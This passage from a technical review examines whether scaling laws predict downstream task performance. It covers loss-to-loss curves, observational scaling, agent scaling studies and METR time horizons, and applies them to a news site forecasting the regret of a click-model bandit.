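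Work from 2026 has not solved the problem of predicting task performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can substantially change its scores even when the amount of pretraining computation stays the same. For models of chemical structures, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) confirms that loss falls steadily as model size and data increase, then examines settings where loss alone fails to predict performance on later tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

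### Predicting one loss from another

Accuracy causes much of the trouble, so some researchers predict the loss on the task instead. For a multiple-choice question, this is the loss on the right answer when the model reads the question as ordinary text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text, some containing only code, and fitted

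$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\left(L_{\text{train}}-E_{\text{train}}\right)^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}}.$$

$E_{\text{train}}$ is the floor of the ordinary scaling law for the training text. $E_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text of the same kind. If $\kappa$ is above 1, equal reductions in training loss lower the task loss by less and less.

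The curves held well for models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fit. They can also reduce the number of training runs needed on a new collection. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a scaling law to a full set of runs on one collection, then used only eight runs on another to translate it into a law for that collection. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss, while a law fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 98%. The error in predicting a large model's task loss averaged 1.2% to 1.6% on HellaSwag, depending on the method, but 10% to 18% on ARC-Easy.

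For a site whose new articles differ from its old ones, the most important constant is $E_{\text{task}}$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that it could be well above the loss that a model trained directly on the other collection would reach. They also found that as models trained on English text improved on English, their loss on code fell by less and less. On this evidence, a model trained on unlimited records from last year could still have a substantial excess loss on this year's articles. The size of that excess is uncertain because it depends on estimated floors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of these floors explain many of the cases where their curves fail.

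### Equal loss and unequal ability

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will do about equally well on later tasks. The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and tested whether changing one feature of the training at a time shifted the curve relating one loss to another. Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot. Changing the type of network shifted it only slightly, even when a transformer was replaced with Mamba, which works on a different principle. Changes in model size or optimiser settings had little or no effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the link between loss and task performance "perplexity-capability correspondence", where perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

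However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance by task loss, which can follow a regular curve even when a model fails the task. Their Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss there followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other tests.

An earlier study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they perform on later tasks. Models did better on them when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Ordinarily trained models did better than models deliberately trained to reach the same loss but transfer poorly, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

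The two studies may disagree about model size because they covered different ranges of loss. The earlier study found the clearest differences when the loss was close to its minimum, and models of varied web text are probably still some way above their minimum. Click models are more likely to be near theirs, since even a constant prediction can come within 3% of the lowest possible loss. A site should therefore be cautious about treating two click models as interchangeable just because their losses match.

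### Using more than the average loss

Average loss doesn't show where a model's errors are. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual scaling curves for assuming that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. It instead trains a network to forecast a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. A site could more simply report the loss separately for each type of article, and separately for the first few visitors and for later ones. This would have exposed the errors of Cai and colleagues' safe-and-risky model, which all concerned risky articles.

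The version of a model with the lowest loss is not always the best at tasks. In the graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, a tournament that compared checkpoints by coverage chose versions that solved more problems than the version with the lowest KL divergence when each was given several attempts.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training computation, without using loss. It finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

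In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predict scores on hard tests from scores on easier ones. They collected results for 77 published models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation across standard benchmarks. They used 47 weaker models to fit S-shaped curves relating a weighted sum of these numbers to the score on a harder test, then tested the curves on 30 stronger models. They also published their formulas in May 2024, before 20 further models were released, and the predictions held up well on tasks that others had called emergent.

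They applied the method to two collections of tasks in which a language model acts over many steps, and predicted GPT-4's overall score from much weaker models. This is good evidence that a model's ability to act is related to its ability on ordinary tests. But only a few models were strong enough to test the predictions on, and both results are averages over many tasks. The method also requires a finished model to test, so it can't give a site the forecast it wants before collecting more data.

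### Agents that choose their own actions

A few scaling studies concern agents that play games. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained agents by trial and error. Because game scores may not improve smoothly, they replaced each score with *intrinsic performance*, the least computation needed to train a model in the family to reach that score. Intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. But a developer can convert a forecast of intrinsic performance back into a score only if some models have already reached that score.

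Tuyls and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained agents to copy recorded play in Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Prediction loss and average score both improved smoothly as computation increased, and the two were strongly correlated. Among studies of agents, this one gives the most direct support for a curve relating loss to performance. However, an agent that copies good play doesn't have to work out for itself which uncertain actions are worth trying.

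*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce et al., 2024) covered both imitation and *world models*, which predict what will happen next in a game. It again found power laws, with constants that depended heavily on the task, the type of network and how images were converted into tokens. These laws describe loss, so they give only the first of the two curves.

None of the three studies measures regret on unseen tasks. They test agents in the games used for training and don't compare the agents' reward with that of the best action in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues compared held-out loss with regret, which is closer to what a news site needs, but they used simulated clicks and didn't use the comparison to predict the regret of a model trained on more data.

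### Scores that rise with release date

Charts of test scores against release date can look like scaling laws, but they show how scores change over time, not how they change with scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known example. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5.

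A scaling study varies the amount of data or computation and keeps the method the same. Between releases, developers may simultaneously change the data, the model's size, the later training and the surrounding software. The trend across releases can support a forecast of what companies will release if they keep investing and inventing at a similar pace. It can't show how much any one change contributed, so a site can't use it to estimate the effect of doubling its click records.

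The forecast also depends heavily on the period used to estimate the trend. METR's doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 17 and the second by less than 4. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Another limit is that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026. It had just added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it gives as at least 16 hours. That figure is only a lower limit, so it can't show whether the latest models are still on the trend.

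### What a site can expect and what it must test

If a site adds more articles of the same kind without changing its network or decision rule, and the held-out loss falls, its operators can reasonably expect better decisions on average. The evidence doesn't show how much regret will fall, or that it will fall for every type of article.

The site can look for its own second curve by training the network on six quantities of data, from 250 to 8,000 articles, and running Thompson sampling with each model on the same 500 simulated days of held-out articles. If regret varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of each model's average regret is about 0.002, or somewhat more because the days share articles. The site would then fit the curve to the five models trained on the least data and predict the regret of the sixth. If the prediction misses by much more than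 the margin of error, the site has no basis for extending the curve to 80,000 articles.

Success would justify only a modest extrapolation, and only for the same setup, since a different archive or decision rule could shift the curve. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how visitors respond to articles they were never shown, which the site has to check in a trial on real visitors.
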